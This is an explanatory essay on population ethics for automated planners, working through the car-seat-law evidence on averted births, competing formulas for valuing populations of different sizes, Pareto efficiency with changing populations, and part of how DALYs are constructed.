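# How an AI planner should value actions that change who will ever exist

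## Policies that change who is born

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will live and who they will be. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the field its modern form in the 1970s. Economists face its questions whenever a policy changes the number of births, and AI designers face them once a system has to choose among policies by their results.

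A *planner* is a person, agency or AI system that chooses between options by comparing their effects on a whole population. For example, a health ministry is a planner when it chooses between two measles vaccines. The planner's *objective* is the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize, such as the number of children who die of measles each year. Judging an option also requires a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without it. If 40 children die in a year with the vaccine and 100 would have died without it, the vaccine averted 60 deaths. Similarly, an averted birth is one that would have happened without the policy but does not happen with it.

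### Car seats and third children

Since the late 1970s, US states have required young children to ride in safety seats. The early laws typically covered children up to about age three, and by 2020 the median age limit was eight. Many ordinary cars can't fit three child seats in the back row, so a couple with two small children may need a larger car before they have a third. *Car Seats as Contraception* (Nickerson and Solomon, 2024) estimates that when both of a woman's two children are under the age limit, her chance of giving birth in a given year falls by 0.73 percentage points. It also estimates that in 2017 the laws prevented the deaths of 57 children in car crashes and reduced births by 8,000.

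The study relies on differences in the age limit for car seats between states and years. A mother with a six-year-old and a four-year-old needs two seats where the limit is eight, but only one where it is five. In the working-paper version of *Car Seats as Contraception*, Nickerson and Solomon (2020) compared such mothers across about 70 million woman-years from 1973 to 2017, reconstructed from census surveys. They controlled for the children's ages and for the general birth rate among women with the same number of children in the same county and year, so a local trend toward smaller families cannot produce the result by itself. In a given year, 9.36% of women aged 18 to 35 with two children gave birth, so the estimated fall is about one in thirteen of those births.

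Nickerson and Solomon also checked cases where crowding in the back seat should not matter. They found no significant effect when only one of two children needed a car seat. They also found no fall in births among households without a car, or among those without an adult man, where an older child can often sit in front. Some families only delay having another child until the eldest outgrows the seat. By simulating women's lives from age 18 to 35, Nickerson and Solomon estimated that about 71% of the fall in births is permanent. The figure of 8,000 covers only that part.

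Whether the laws did more good than harm depends on *w*, the value of a life that would otherwise not start as a fraction of the value of saving an existing life. In units of one child's life saved, the net value of the laws in 2017 is 57 − 8,000*w*, which is zero when *w* is 57/8,000, or about 1/140. The working paper's most favorable estimate is 140 deaths prevented instead of 57, which raises the break-even point to about 1/57.

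| Weight on new lives | Averted births, in lives saved | Net value with 57 averted deaths | Net value with 140 averted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +57 | +140 |
| 1/200 | 40 | +17 | +100 |
| 1/100 | 80 | −23 | +60 |
| 1/50 | 160 | −103 | −20 |
| 1 | 8,000 | −7,943 | −7,860 |

This calculation leaves out the price of the seats, lesser injuries, and a third child's effects on the parents and other people. Even so, a planner who thinks a missing birth matters only a fiftieth as much as a child's death would reject the laws on either estimate of deaths.

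Robert VerBruggen, reviewing the working paper for the Institute for Family Studies, thought the design careful but pointed out that it infers a woman's past births from the children living with her at the time of the survey, so it misses children who have died or live elsewhere. He was more puzzled by the results for mothers with no man in the household. The estimates imply that these mothers become about 1.1 percentage points more likely to have another child when both existing children need car seats. Having a free front seat explains why the laws would not deter them, but not why they would have more children. Households without a car show a similar rise of about 0.8 points. Both unexplained effects are larger than the headline effect, which is a serious reason to doubt its size.

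The estimate also depends on the years used. When Nickerson and Solomon used only data from 2000 onwards, the fall shrank to 0.48 points, yet over 90% of the births they count as lost since 1980 date from those years. Crudely scaling down the 8,000 averted births in proportion gives about 5,200 and a break-even weight near 1/90.

Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2020), questioned the mechanism in *Three car seats?*. He noted that three 17-inch seats, at about $50 each, need roughly 51 inches of width, and that a Toyota Corolla has 52. He thought such a mild hassle could hardly stop many people from having a child. But parents may not know about narrow seats, or may not want to wrestle with them. In an unfinished draft, *Do Car Seat Laws Cause People to Buy Larger Cars?*, Fillmore, Hall and Ho (2021) compared van and SUV ownership between households with two or three children and childless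 ones. The gap was about 12 points wider where the age limit was four or higher than where it was under two. That supports the first half of the mechanism, though they found no matching rise in the total number of large vehicles in each state.

The estimate of averted deaths is even weaker. In most of their specifications, Nickerson and Solomon could not rule out that the laws saved nobody. Crash deaths of children up to age eight fell by 73% between 1978 and 2017, but deaths at ages nine to twelve, which the laws mostly did not cover, fell by 72%. Levitt had already found in *Evidence that Seat Belts are as Effective as Child Safety Seats* (2005) that ordinary belts prevent deaths as well as child seats do from age two, and Jones and Ziebarth confirmed this in *Successful Scientific Replication and Extension of Levitt (2008)* (2016). Researchers at Ohio State University also found that the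 laws have little effect on parents who are not already safety-conscious, which lowers the benefit further.

The two headline figures appear to use different counterfactuals. The figure of 8,000 births is measured against an age limit of three, and the figure of 57 deaths against no requirement. This probably matters little for births, since the simulations give nearly the same total for limits of two and three, but using the same baseline could raise or lower the estimate of deaths.

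The exact break-even weight is therefore uncertain. The verdict at full weight is much more certain, because if the estimate of missing births were fifty times too high, they would still outnumber even 140 averted deaths.

The legal limits are still rising. From January 1, 2027, California will require children aged 8 to 16 to pass a five-step fit test before using a seat belt without a booster (Marsden, *California's New Child Seat Belt Law*, 2026). Supporters call this a safety win, according to *California children must soon fulfill new rules before riding in a car* (Scripps News, 2026). In *California versus babies*, Carney (2026) attacks it as one more cost of having children.

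### How well, how many, and who

A policy can change how well people live, how many people live, and which people live. The car-seat laws do all three, but the usual evaluation methods fit only changes in how well people live.

Health economists use years of healthy life to measure how well people live. A *QALY*, or quality-adjusted life year, is a gain of one year in full health or the equivalent. If an illness makes each year worth 0.7 of a healthy one, ten years with it equal 7 QALYs. A *DALY*, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, measured against an ideal lifespan. If that lifespan is 85 years, a child who dies at five adds 80 DALYs. A planner tries to keep total DALYs low. Neither definition specifies whether a child who is never born has lost anything.

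Both units also measure only health. *Lifetime wellbeing* is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A woman who loses a leg at thirty but has close friends and work she enjoys may have fewer QALYs than a healthy, lonely neighbor but higher lifetime wellbeing. A life at zero on this scale is neither good nor bad for the person, and a *life worth living* is one above zero. Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, suggest picturing the zero point by imagining a good life getting steadily worse until it becomes a short life of constant abuse, crossing zero somewhere along the way. A happy life with occasional migraines is well above zero.

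Policies can have enormous effects on how many people live. Kuruc and colleagues cite the economist Angus Deaton's figures for the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, in which around 35 million people starved and perhaps 40 million births never took place. Economists have methods for valuing the deaths, but it is an open question whether the missing births should also count as a loss. The same question arises with ordinary policy. An essay in The Economist reports an estimate that a ten-percentage-point rise in European unemployment would mean nine fewer children per 100 women.

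Saving lives also changes the number of births. The same essay describes a 1981 calculation by the economist W. Brian Arthur, in which 100 road deaths prevented 32 future births and 100 cancer deaths prevented two, because road victims are younger. Counting descendants would make little difference to the car-seat calculation, however, because the children the laws saved and the children who were never born would have had families of about the same size.

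A policy's least obvious effect is on which people will live. Parfit showed that this effect raises a serious difficulty, which philosophers call the *non-identity problem*. The Economist retells a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. A woman has a temporary vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will suffer from headaches later in life; if she waits, her child will not. Waiting seems clearly better, yet conceiving now would harm nobody, as long as the child's life is worth living. A later conception would join a different egg and sperm and so produce a different person, and the child with headaches would never have existed.

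The same reasoning covers nearly all large policies. Kuruc and colleagues give the example of a big fiscal stimulus bill. If it changes people's behavior at all, it changes when some of them conceive, which is enough to produce different children. Those children grow up, meet partners and alter the timing of other conceptions, until the policy has changed the whole set of future citizens. Car seat laws show an early stage of this process. Compared with an age limit of two years, the laws since 1980 immediately reduced births by about 209,000, of which Nickerson and Solomon judged 147,000 permanent. The other 62,000 or so were delays, in which the family later had a different child from the one it would have had without the law.

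A planner might hope to avoid the problem by considering only people who exist either way, that is, under every option it compares. Over a long horizon that leaves almost no one except those already conceived or soon to be. It can also make the planner's preferences run in a circle. In an example from Kuruc and colleagues, the numbers are lifetime wellbeing and a dash means that the person never exists:

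| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 9 | – |
| Person 2 | 10 | – | 11 |
| Person 3 | – | 9 | 0 |

Suppose a planner compares each pair of outcomes by looking only at people who exist in both. Only Person 1 exists in both X and Y, and does better in X, so X beats Y. Only Person 3 exists in both Y and Z, and does better in Y, so Y beats Z. Only Person 2 exists in both Z and X, and does better in Z, so Z beats X and no option is best. The opposite rule, which treats never existing as a loss to the person who would have lived, also has a problem if an improvement must leave nobody worse off. Almost any policy change replaces some future people with others, so almost any change would count as harming someone.

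### Why an automated planner needs a number

Human analysts have mostly not stated what value they give to a birth. The Economist quotes John Broome, a moral philosopher at Oxford, as observing in 2001 that people who evaluate policies assume changes in population are neither good nor bad in themselves. Agencies' responsibilities also make births easy to overlook. Nickerson and Solomon point out that the US traffic safety agency is responsible for reducing crash deaths, while no equivalent agency is responsible for increasing births. They think the most likely explanation for car seat laws is that regulators did not know about the effect on families.

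An official who does learn of it can respond without naming a figure. She can ask for more evidence, exempt families with three children, or drop a rule she finds absurd. Current uses of AI in government still allow this. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations, some of them in under 20 minutes. The staff would still decide whether the effects of a drafted rule are worth having.

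An automated planner in the strict sense uses its objective to score each option and picks the one with the best score. If the objective has no term for births, the planner chooses as if new lives had zero weight. Suppose one age limit prevents 57 deaths and 8,000 births, and another prevents 56 deaths and no births. A planner that only minimizes deaths picks the first, and would do so however many births it prevented.

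Even if an AI system built on a language model can weigh things without a formula, as the official does, its choices would still imply a weight. Choosing the first limit over the second on these effects alone makes sense only if a new life is worth less than 1/8,000 as much as a saved one. Nobody would have decided on that figure, and the system's next choice might imply a different one.

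## Formulas for comparing populations of different sizes

When every option contains the same people, maximizing their total wellbeing and maximizing their average wellbeing always lead to the same choice, because the average is the total divided by a fixed number. When the number of people varies between options, the two can lead to different choices. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for such cases, most of which are formulas that score each option based on the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who ever lives under it.

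### Five rules and one example

Suppose ten people each have a lifetime wellbeing of 80. An eleventh person might be born whose life would have a wellbeing of 40 and be well worth living. The birth would not affect the other ten.

Suppose a population of ten people has an average lifetime wellbeing of 80, and an eleventh person is born whose lifetime wellbeing will be 40. On the *total view*, one population is better than another if the sum of its members' lifetime wellbeing is higher. The birth raises the sum from 800 to 840, so it is an improvement. On the *average view*, the population with the higher average is better. The birth lowers the average from 80 to about 76.4, so it makes things worse.

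A *critical level* is the lifetime wellbeing a new life must exceed for adding it to count as an improvement. The formula subtracts this level from each person's lifetime wellbeing and adds up the results. With a critical level of 50, the ten people at 80 contribute 30 each and the eleventh, at 40, contributes −10, so the score falls from 300 to 290.

Greaves's *Population axiology* describes a compromise called a *variable-value* theory, in which extra people matter less the more people there already are. The score is average welfare multiplied by a function *g*(*n*) of the number of people, which rises steeply at first and then levels off below a ceiling. One such function is *g*(*n*) = 100*n*/(*n* + 100), which is about 9.1 for ten people and 50 for a hundred, and never reaches 100. With this function, adding one person at 40 to ten people at 80 raises the score from 727.3 to 756.8. Adding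 the same person to 1,000 people at 80 lowers it slightly, from 7,272.7 to 7,269.8. The change from gain to loss comes at an existing population of 100.

Finally, a planner can count only people who exist either way. Their total is 800 with or without the eleventh person, so the birth makes no difference.

In the table, *n* is the number of people, *a* is their average wellbeing and *c* is the critical level.

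| Rule | Formula | Ten people | Eleven people | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | *n* × *a* | 800 | 840 | +40 |
| Average | *a* | 80 | 76.4 | −3.6 |
| Critical level of 50 | *n* × (*a* − *c*) | 300 | 290 | −10 |
| Variable value | *a* × *g*(*n*) | 727.3 | 756.8 | +29.5 |
| People who exist either way | sum of their wellbeing | 800 | 800 | 0 |

The changes +40 and −3.6 are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared. A planner can instead compare the value of a new life with the value of saving one under the same rule. The ratio of the two is the weight on new lives from the car-seat calculation. Suppose a full life is worth 80 and a life that ends in early childhood is worth 5, so that saving a child adds 75. On the total view, a new full life adds 80, a weight slightly above 1. With a critical level of 50, it adds 30, a weight of 0.4. On the average view, it adds nothing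 if the average is already 80. The car-seat laws broke even at a weight of about 1/140. To get that weight, a planner would have to set the critical level at about 79.5, almost exactly the wellbeing of a typical life.

### What each rule costs

The total view implies what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. For any population, however well off, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. Ten people at 80 have a total of 800, so 801 people at 1 would be better. Some philosophers accept this. Greaves cites Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, who think the intuition against it comes from biases, such as difficulty grasping very large numbers. Kuruc and colleagues report a 2021 statement in which a large group of population ethicists agreed that an adequate theory need not avoid the conclusion.

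The average view avoids it but has stranger implications. Adding one person at −10, whose life is worse than no life at all, to the original ten people brings the average down to 71.8. Adding ten people at 40 instead brings it down to 60. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the miserable person than the ten people with good lives, which philosophers call the *sadistic conclusion*. The average view also implies that a single excellent generation followed by extinction is better than a long history of very slightly less excellent generations.

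Another problem is that the average covers everyone who ever lives, including the long dead. Kuruc and colleagues imagine a parent who can have one child and spend heavily on it, or two children with ordinary care. The parent's wellbeing is 50 either way, an only child's would be 40, and two children's would be 5 and 50. If the only other person counted is the ancient mathematician Euclid, whose unknown wellbeing is *E*, the averages are (90 + *E*)/3 with one child and (105 + *E*)/4 with two, so one child is better only if *E* is above −45. Evidence that Euclid lived in agony could therefore change how many children the parent should have, which is absurd.

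A critical-level formula avoids this, because Euclid adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. It still implies a milder repugnant conclusion. With a critical level of 50, people at 51 contribute 1 each, so 301 of them are better than the ten people at 80. That may be acceptable if 51 is a fairly good life. But a critical level above zero brings back the sadistic conclusion. Adding the person at −10 lowers the total by 60 and adding the ten at 40 lowers it by 100, so the formula favors adding the person at −10. If a planner raises the critical level to make the repugnant conclusion milder, the sadistic conclusion gets worse, because adding even better lives then lowers the total.

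Variable-value theories avoid the original repugnant conclusion because of the ceiling. With the function above, no number of people at 1 can score more than 100 in total, while the ten people at 80 score 727. In large populations, though, the formula behaves almost like the average. If 1,000 people already live at 80, adding the miserable person is again better than adding the ten at 40. Past people also count, so if historians raised their estimates of the population of ancient Greece, the value of a birth today would fall.

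The philosopher Theodore Sider constructed a formula that avoids the repugnant conclusion and never treats adding a good life as making an outcome worse. It ranks people with positive wellbeing from best off to worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. But it favors inequality. Suppose the first weight is 1 and each later weight is the previous one divided by 1.1. If Jim has a wellbeing of 100 and Bob has 20, their score is 100 + 20/1.1, or about 118.2. If both had 61, their total wellbeing would be higher and equally shared, but their score would be only about 116.5. Sider offered the formula as a counterexample and did not believe it was correct.

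Yew-Kwang Ng, Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved *impossibility theorems*, which show that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of attractive conditions together. One set requires that a ranking avoid the repugnant conclusion, never count adding a good life as a loss, and never prefer inequality for its own sake. Other theorems replace the condition about good lives with one that rules out the sadistic conclusion. Greaves notes that accepting the repugnant conclusion and its close relatives avoids the conflict in every one of these theorems. That doesn't make the total view correct, but any ranking that avoids the repugnant conclusion must violate some other attractive condition.

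There is also a positive argument for adding up. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, consider a planner who ranks populations by how many people occupy each possible position in life. They impose three conditions:

- The planner can compare any two populations, and the comparisons are consistent with each other.
- Adding the same group of people to both populations never changes which is better.
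- If one population is better than another, then enough copies of that difference can outweigh any other difference.

Under these conditions together, the planner must assign a number to each position and add the numbers. A position gets zero if the planner would be indifferent to adding a person in it. The total view and the critical-level view both have this form, and they differ only in whether a life at zero is also neutral for the person living it. The average view fails the second condition, as the case of Euclid shows. The third condition is more open to doubt. Rusonik and Gilboa point out that it allows somebody's death to be outweighed if enough people earn $1,100 a month instead of $1,000, and they do not present their result as a defense of utilitarianism.

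Counting only people who exist either way has another difficulty besides leaving out most future people. The verdict on two options can depend on a third:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 51 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 50 | 90 |
| Option 3 | 50 | – |

If only options 1 and 2 are available, Anna and Ben both exist either way, and option 2 is clearly better. If we add option 3, in which Ben doesn't exist, only Anna counts, so option 1 wins by one point even though the first two options haven't changed.

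Counting only people who are alive now does not help either, because the planner would then be indifferent between a future generation in bliss and one in torment. Counting only people who actually come to exist makes the right answer depend on what the planner does. If the planner brings about a mediocre future with one set of people instead of a wonderful future with different people, the mediocre future counts as better, because only the people in it ever exist.

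### The argument against neutrality

*Neutrality* is the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) illustrates the view's appeal with a couple who would neither gain nor lose by having a child. The child would have a good life and harm nobody, but the couple decide against it for some unimportant reason. Few people would say they have done wrong.

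Narveson also argued for neutrality on the grounds that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been worse for her, but there would have been no one for it to be worse for.

Broome shows that neutrality leads to a contradiction if "neither better nor worse" means "equally good." In world X, ten people each have a welfare of 80. World Y adds an eleventh person at 40, and world Z instead adds the same person at 60. That person's life is good in both Y and Z.

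1. By neutrality, X and Y are equally good.
2. By neutrality, X and Z are equally good.
3. Two things that are exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other, so Y and Z are equally good.
4. But Z is better than Y. The same eleven people exist in both, one of them is better off in Z, and nobody is worse off.

Steps 3 and 4 cannot both be true, so at least one assumption must be false. The argument does not assume that births are valuable, so a defender of neutrality cannot dismiss it as begging the question.

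Suppose a planner can compare every pair of outcomes. Adding someone at a terrible level of wellbeing is worse than not adding her, and adding someone at a superb level is presumably better, so there should be a level in between where adding her makes no difference. By the argument above, there can be only one such level. Every complete ranking therefore has a critical level, although it may depend on who else exists. On the average view, for example, it is the current average.

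The claim that adding a good life never makes things worse implies that it always makes them better. By assumption, adding an eleventh person at 20 to the ten people does not make things worse. Then raising that person from 20 to 40 is an improvement. The result is therefore better than the original, and it differs only by the addition of someone at 40. The same reasoning works for any life above zero.

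### Replies

Some defenders of neutrality reject the first two steps by saying that X and Y are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. David Heyd and Ralf Bader have defended such views. On the most sweeping version, no two outcomes with different people can be ranked. This avoids the contradiction, since Y and Z contain the same people and the planner can still say that Z is better. The main objection is that it rules out far too many comparisons. Suppose adding one person would turn everyone else's life from bliss into torment. The planner could not call the result worse, because the populations differ. It also could not say that humanity's survival is better or worse than its extinction tomorrow. Bader's version applies only when the number of people differs, but both examples still count against it.

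A more moderate approach uses a *range of critical levels*. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed it from a suggestion of Parfit's. One outcome is better than another only if it has the higher critical-level score at every level in the range. If the range is 30 to 70, adding the person at 40 raises the score from 500 to 510 at a critical level of 30, but lowers it from 100 to 70 at a critical level of 70. The planner therefore cannot rank X against Y, nor can it rank X against Z. But Z scores 20 points more than Y at every level, so Z is better, as it should be.

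To make all good lives neutral, the range would have to run from zero upward without limit. Broome objects that neutral additions can then cancel out bad ones. If two people join the original ten, one at 60 and one at −20, the first addition is neutral and the second is bad, so adding both ought to be bad. Yet adding both contributes 40 points at a critical level of zero and subtracts points at any level above 20, so the planner cannot rank it against adding neither.

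Broome is not sure the theory is to blame. Suppose the same two people would each have 20 instead. Their total would be the same, so if totals settle comparisons between the same people, this package is as good as the other one. But it consists of two neutral additions, so it should not count as bad. The intuition about neutrality thus leads to different judgments of two equally good packages. Broome still thought in 1996 that a range of levels offered the best hope of progress, provided someone could explain what it means for two outcomes to be unranked and what a person should do when facing them.

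In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) keep a single critical level but require a minimum lead before one population counts as at least as good as another. The lead required depends on how much the populations differ in size. With a critical level of 50 and a required lead of 20 for a difference of one person, the person at 40 changes the score by only 10, so the planner could not rank the outcomes. A new person at 80 would raise the score by 30, so adding a sufficiently good life counts as an improvement rather than as neutral.

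Broome also points out that people's intuitions about the couple do not seem confused. If the couple can have a child at 40 or at 60, they may choose 60 or no child, but not 40. If 60 is impossible, they may choose 40 or no child. Perhaps neutrality applies only to which choices are acceptable given the alternatives, not to which outcomes are equally good. Several *person-affecting* theories, which judge a choice by its effects on particular people, take this approach.

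Under one formula, the planner minimizes harm. A person's harm is the gap between the wellbeing she gets and the most she could have had under any available option. Only people who exist in an outcome count toward its total. When X, Y and Z are all available, Y contains 20 points of harm, because the eleventh person gets 40 in Y and could have had 60 in Z. X and Z contain none, so either is acceptable. When Z is unavailable, Y contains no harm either, so X and Y are both acceptable. These are the verdicts that Broome attributes to intuition.

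Under this theory, the fact that someone with a superb life could have had a slightly better one counts against creating her. The theory's most serious problem is the non-identity problem. Neither possible child of the woman with the vitamin deficiency could have been better off, so the theory treats conceiving now and waiting as equally good. Christopher Meacham avoids this by matching people in one outcome with counterparts in another, so that the child with headaches can have a complaint based on the healthier child's life. But this means the theory no longer considers only what happens to particular people.

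The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a two-stage procedure. The planner first groups the options by who exists in them and picks the option with the highest total wellbeing in each group. It then compares the winners from the point of view of the people making the decision, giving everyone else's wellbeing a smaller weight *t*. With X, Y and Z, the first stage eliminates Y. If *t* is zero, X and Z tie in the second stage. If *t* is any higher, the couple ought to have the child. Dasgupta rejects neutrality, so he would not object to that result.

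Broome tests the procedure on a family that already has one child:

| | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second child | 4 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Second child, unequal treatment | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Second child, equal treatment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Equal treatment wins the first stage because its total is 16, against 15 for unequal treatment. In the second stage it scores 12 + 4*t*, against 13 for having no second child, so the family should stop at one child if *t* is below a quarter. Suppose instead that unequal treatment would involve a different second child, perhaps because the parents would conceive at another time. Unequal treatment then forms its own group, passes the first stage and wins the second with 14 + *t*. The right choice changes because the second child would be a different person, even though every number in the table stays the same.

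Broome also doubts Dasgupta's reason for giving possible people less weight. Dasgupta compares them to outsiders, whose claims on a community are weaker than its members' claims. But an outsider exists and can lose by staying outside, while someone who is never conceived has no interests at stake.

### Miserable lives and priority to suffering

Few people are neutral about creating miserable lives. If Broome's couple had a genetic defect that guaranteed their child a short life of pain, most people would think it wrong to conceive. The *asymmetry* is the view that a miserable life counts against creating someone, but a good life does not count in favor. Harm-minimizing theories can include it by treating never existing as a wellbeing of zero when the alternative is a miserable life. A person with a wellbeing of −10 then suffers a harm of 10 by being born.

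The asymmetry is plausible for one couple but much harder to accept for a whole population. Suppose the next generation would contain a million people at welfare level 80 and one at −10. If the good lives count for nothing, the one miserable life makes it better to have no next generation. If the good lives can make up for the miserable one, they are not neutral. Using a range of critical levels avoids both conclusions only by leaving the futures with and without that generation unranked.

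Other views give extra weight to the worst off, whether or not their lives are miserable. *Prioritarianism* does this by transforming each person's wellbeing before adding it up, so that gains count for more when they go to people with less wellbeing. One transformation for positive wellbeing is the square root. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then adds one point, while raising someone from 81 to 84 adds about 0.17. With this transformation, the repugnant conclusion follows at a smaller population size. The ten people at 80 score 89.4, so 90 people at 1 are enough to beat them, compared with 801 on the total view.

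Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed another formula that avoids the repugnant conclusion by weighting people according to their rank, with the most weight on the worst off. But a person's rank depends on everyone else, so, as Kuruc and colleagues point out, the planner would need to know about people in the distant past and future even to assess a policy that does not affect who is born.

The extreme position is *negative utilitarianism*, on which only suffering counts. If the score is the sum of wellbeing below zero, then X, Y and Z all score zero. This avoids Broome's argument by denying step 4, because raising the eleventh person's wellbeing from 40 to 60 has no value. It also means no populated world can be better than an empty one. A less extreme version ranks worlds by suffering first and uses good lives to break ties. That restores step 4, but it violates Rusonik and Gilboa's third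 condition, since no number of good lives could outweigh one painful moment that pushed someone below zero. It also abandons neutrality, because adding a good life would improve any world if suffering stayed the same.

### Pareto efficiency with changing populations

Economists often try to avoid adding up different people's wellbeing by asking whether an outcome is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no feasible alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. That definition assumes the same people exist in every alternative. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) extends it to changing populations in two ways.

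*A-efficiency* compares only people who are alive in both outcomes. One outcome is better than another if some of those people are better off and none are worse off. *P-efficiency* applies the same test to everyone who could exist, and assigns a level of wellbeing to not being born. If that level is zero, the birth of the eleventh person in the running example is an improvement under P-efficiency, because she goes from 0 to 40 and nobody loses. Under A-efficiency, it is neither better nor worse. If the birth would instead lower each of the ten people's wellbeing by one point, the smaller population would be better under A-efficiency. Neither population would be better under P-efficiency, because ten people lose and one gains.

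In slides on the same work, Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006) give the example of a parent with 100 units of goods, in a family with no other income. Each child costs 24 units to raise, not counting what the child consumes. The parent's utility is the sum of the square roots of each family member's consumption, so everyone counts equally. Having two children is best for the parent, with about 17.3 units for each member of the family. Having one child, with 38 units each, is also A-efficient, because any way of adding a second child that benefits the parent makes the first child worse off. A-efficiency therefore gives no reason to choose one of these family sizes over the other.

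P-efficiency has a stronger bias toward large populations. As long as everyone's life is better than not being born, an outcome can be improved on only by one that includes all the same people, because anyone left out would be worse off. No population can be too large by this standard. This matters for pollution taxes. Golosov and colleagues show that a tax on polluting goods can make each person pollute the right amount but does not correct for the number of people. Adding a tax on births produces an A-improvement, but it cannot be a P-improvement if it prevents the births of people whose lives would have been good.

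A-efficiency has a different flaw, which is that its comparisons can run in a circle. The earlier table with options X, Y and Z was one example, and Broome, in *Efficiency and future generations*, gives a simpler one. With numbers in place of his letters, it looks like this:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option P | 9 | 10 | – |
| Option Q | – | 9 | 10 |
| Option R | 10 | – | 9 |

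As before, each pair of options has only one person in common. P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, so none is A-efficient. Yet every option contains one person at 9 and one at 10, so a planner who ignored identities would value all three options equally.

Golosov and colleagues acknowledge that an A-efficient outcome may not exist for this reason, though they find that one usually does. Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2014) found that in many economic models, no A-efficient outcome treats siblings alike while families have at least one child but fewer than the maximum. They suggest using P-efficiency instead, and assigning the unborn a level of wellbeing that depends on how well the people who are born live.

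Almost any policy changes who is born, so A-efficiency also leaves out most future people, while nearly everything is P-efficient. Under Broome's own solution, a change is an improvement if some present people prefer it, none object, and the goods left for future people are at least as valuable as before. This test doesn't require knowing who the future people will be, but it doesn't account for how many of them will share the goods, so leaving the same resources to twice as many people would pass.

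### An adjustable welfare function

Efficiency leaves most choices open, so a planner that must always choose needs a complete ranking. One recent proposal, by Piacquadio (2022), in *Intergenerational Population Ethics*, derives the balance between the size of a generation and its wellbeing from parents' own preferences about how many children to have. Kuruc and colleagues instead propose a single function with adjustable settings, so that an analyst can see how far a result depends on the ethical assumptions. A simple version is

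score = *n*^β × (average of *f*(*w*) − *f*(*c*))

where *n* is the number of people, *w* is a person's lifetime wellbeing and *c* is the critical level. The exponent β controls how much numbers matter, and *f* controls how much priority goes to people who are worse off. If *f* leaves wellbeing unchanged, there is no such priority.

| Rule | β | *c* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0 | unchanged |
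| Average | 0 | any | unchanged |
| Critical level | 1 | above 0 | unchanged |
| Diminishing value of numbers | between 0 and 1 | 0 | unchanged |
| Prioritarian total | 1 | 0 | gains count for less at higher wellbeing |

In the running example with *c* at zero and no priority for the worse off, adding the eleventh person lowers the score when β is below about 0.49 and raises it when β is higher. The effect of the critical level also depends on β. At β = 0.5 the birth is a very small gain, and a critical level of 10 is enough to make it a loss. At β = 1 the critical level would have to be above 40 to make the birth a loss.

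An exponent is simpler than the function *g*(*n*) used earlier, but *n*^β grows without limit, so the repugnant conclusion still follows, though it requires a larger population. At β = 0.5, 64,001 people at a wellbeing of 1 rank above the ten people at 80. To avoid the conclusion, the analyst would have to replace *n*^β with a function that levels off.

The formula can also imitate a range of critical levels. The analyst sets β to 1, calculates the scores at every level in the range, and calls one policy better than another only if it scores higher at all of them. But no settings will reproduce the rule of counting only people who exist either way, or the theories that minimize harm. Those views depend on which people would exist under each option, while the formula uses only how many people there are and how well they live.

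## How DALYs treat births and people never born

The formulas in the previous section need a figure for each person's lifetime wellbeing, which health agencies don't have. Much of global health uses DALYs instead. The best-known source of DALY figures is the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury. Its method defines quite precisely how many DALYs to count for a death, but its implications for births are harder to work out.

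### From deaths and illnesses to DALYs

A DALY total is the sum of two parts. *Years of life lost* are the number of deaths at each age multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at that age. *Years lived with disability* are the number of people who have a condition in a given year multiplied by its *disability weight*, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead. The 2023 edition of the study still calculates DALYs this way, as *The State of Health in Jordan, 1990–2023* explains.

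To count the years lost to a death, the study uses one table of remaining life expectancy for the whole world, based on the lowest death rate in each age group among countries with more than five million people. *The Construction of the DALY* (Anand and Reddy, 2019) reports that the 2016 table gives a newborn 86.60 more years and a 40-year-old 47.21. A woman's death at 40 therefore adds 47.21 DALYs, whether she lived in Japan or Mozambique. This is slightly more than the 46.60 found by subtracting 40 from 86.60, because anyone who reaches 40 has survived the risks of earlier ages. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) warns analysts against the subtraction for this reason, though it is good enough for rough examples.

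Campbell (2025), in *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions*, gives the 2010 edition's weights for tuberculosis as 0.331 without HIV and 0.399 with it. If the woman who died at 40 had had tuberculosis without HIV for her last ten years, the illness would add 3.31 DALYs, bringing her total to 50.52.

The weights now measure only health. For the 2010 edition, researchers described two hypothetical people to members of the public and asked which one was healthier. A condition that ruins someone's plans without making her ill can therefore get a very small weight. Plant, McGuire and Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute point out that the scale also stops at 1, so it cannot represent a life worse than death.

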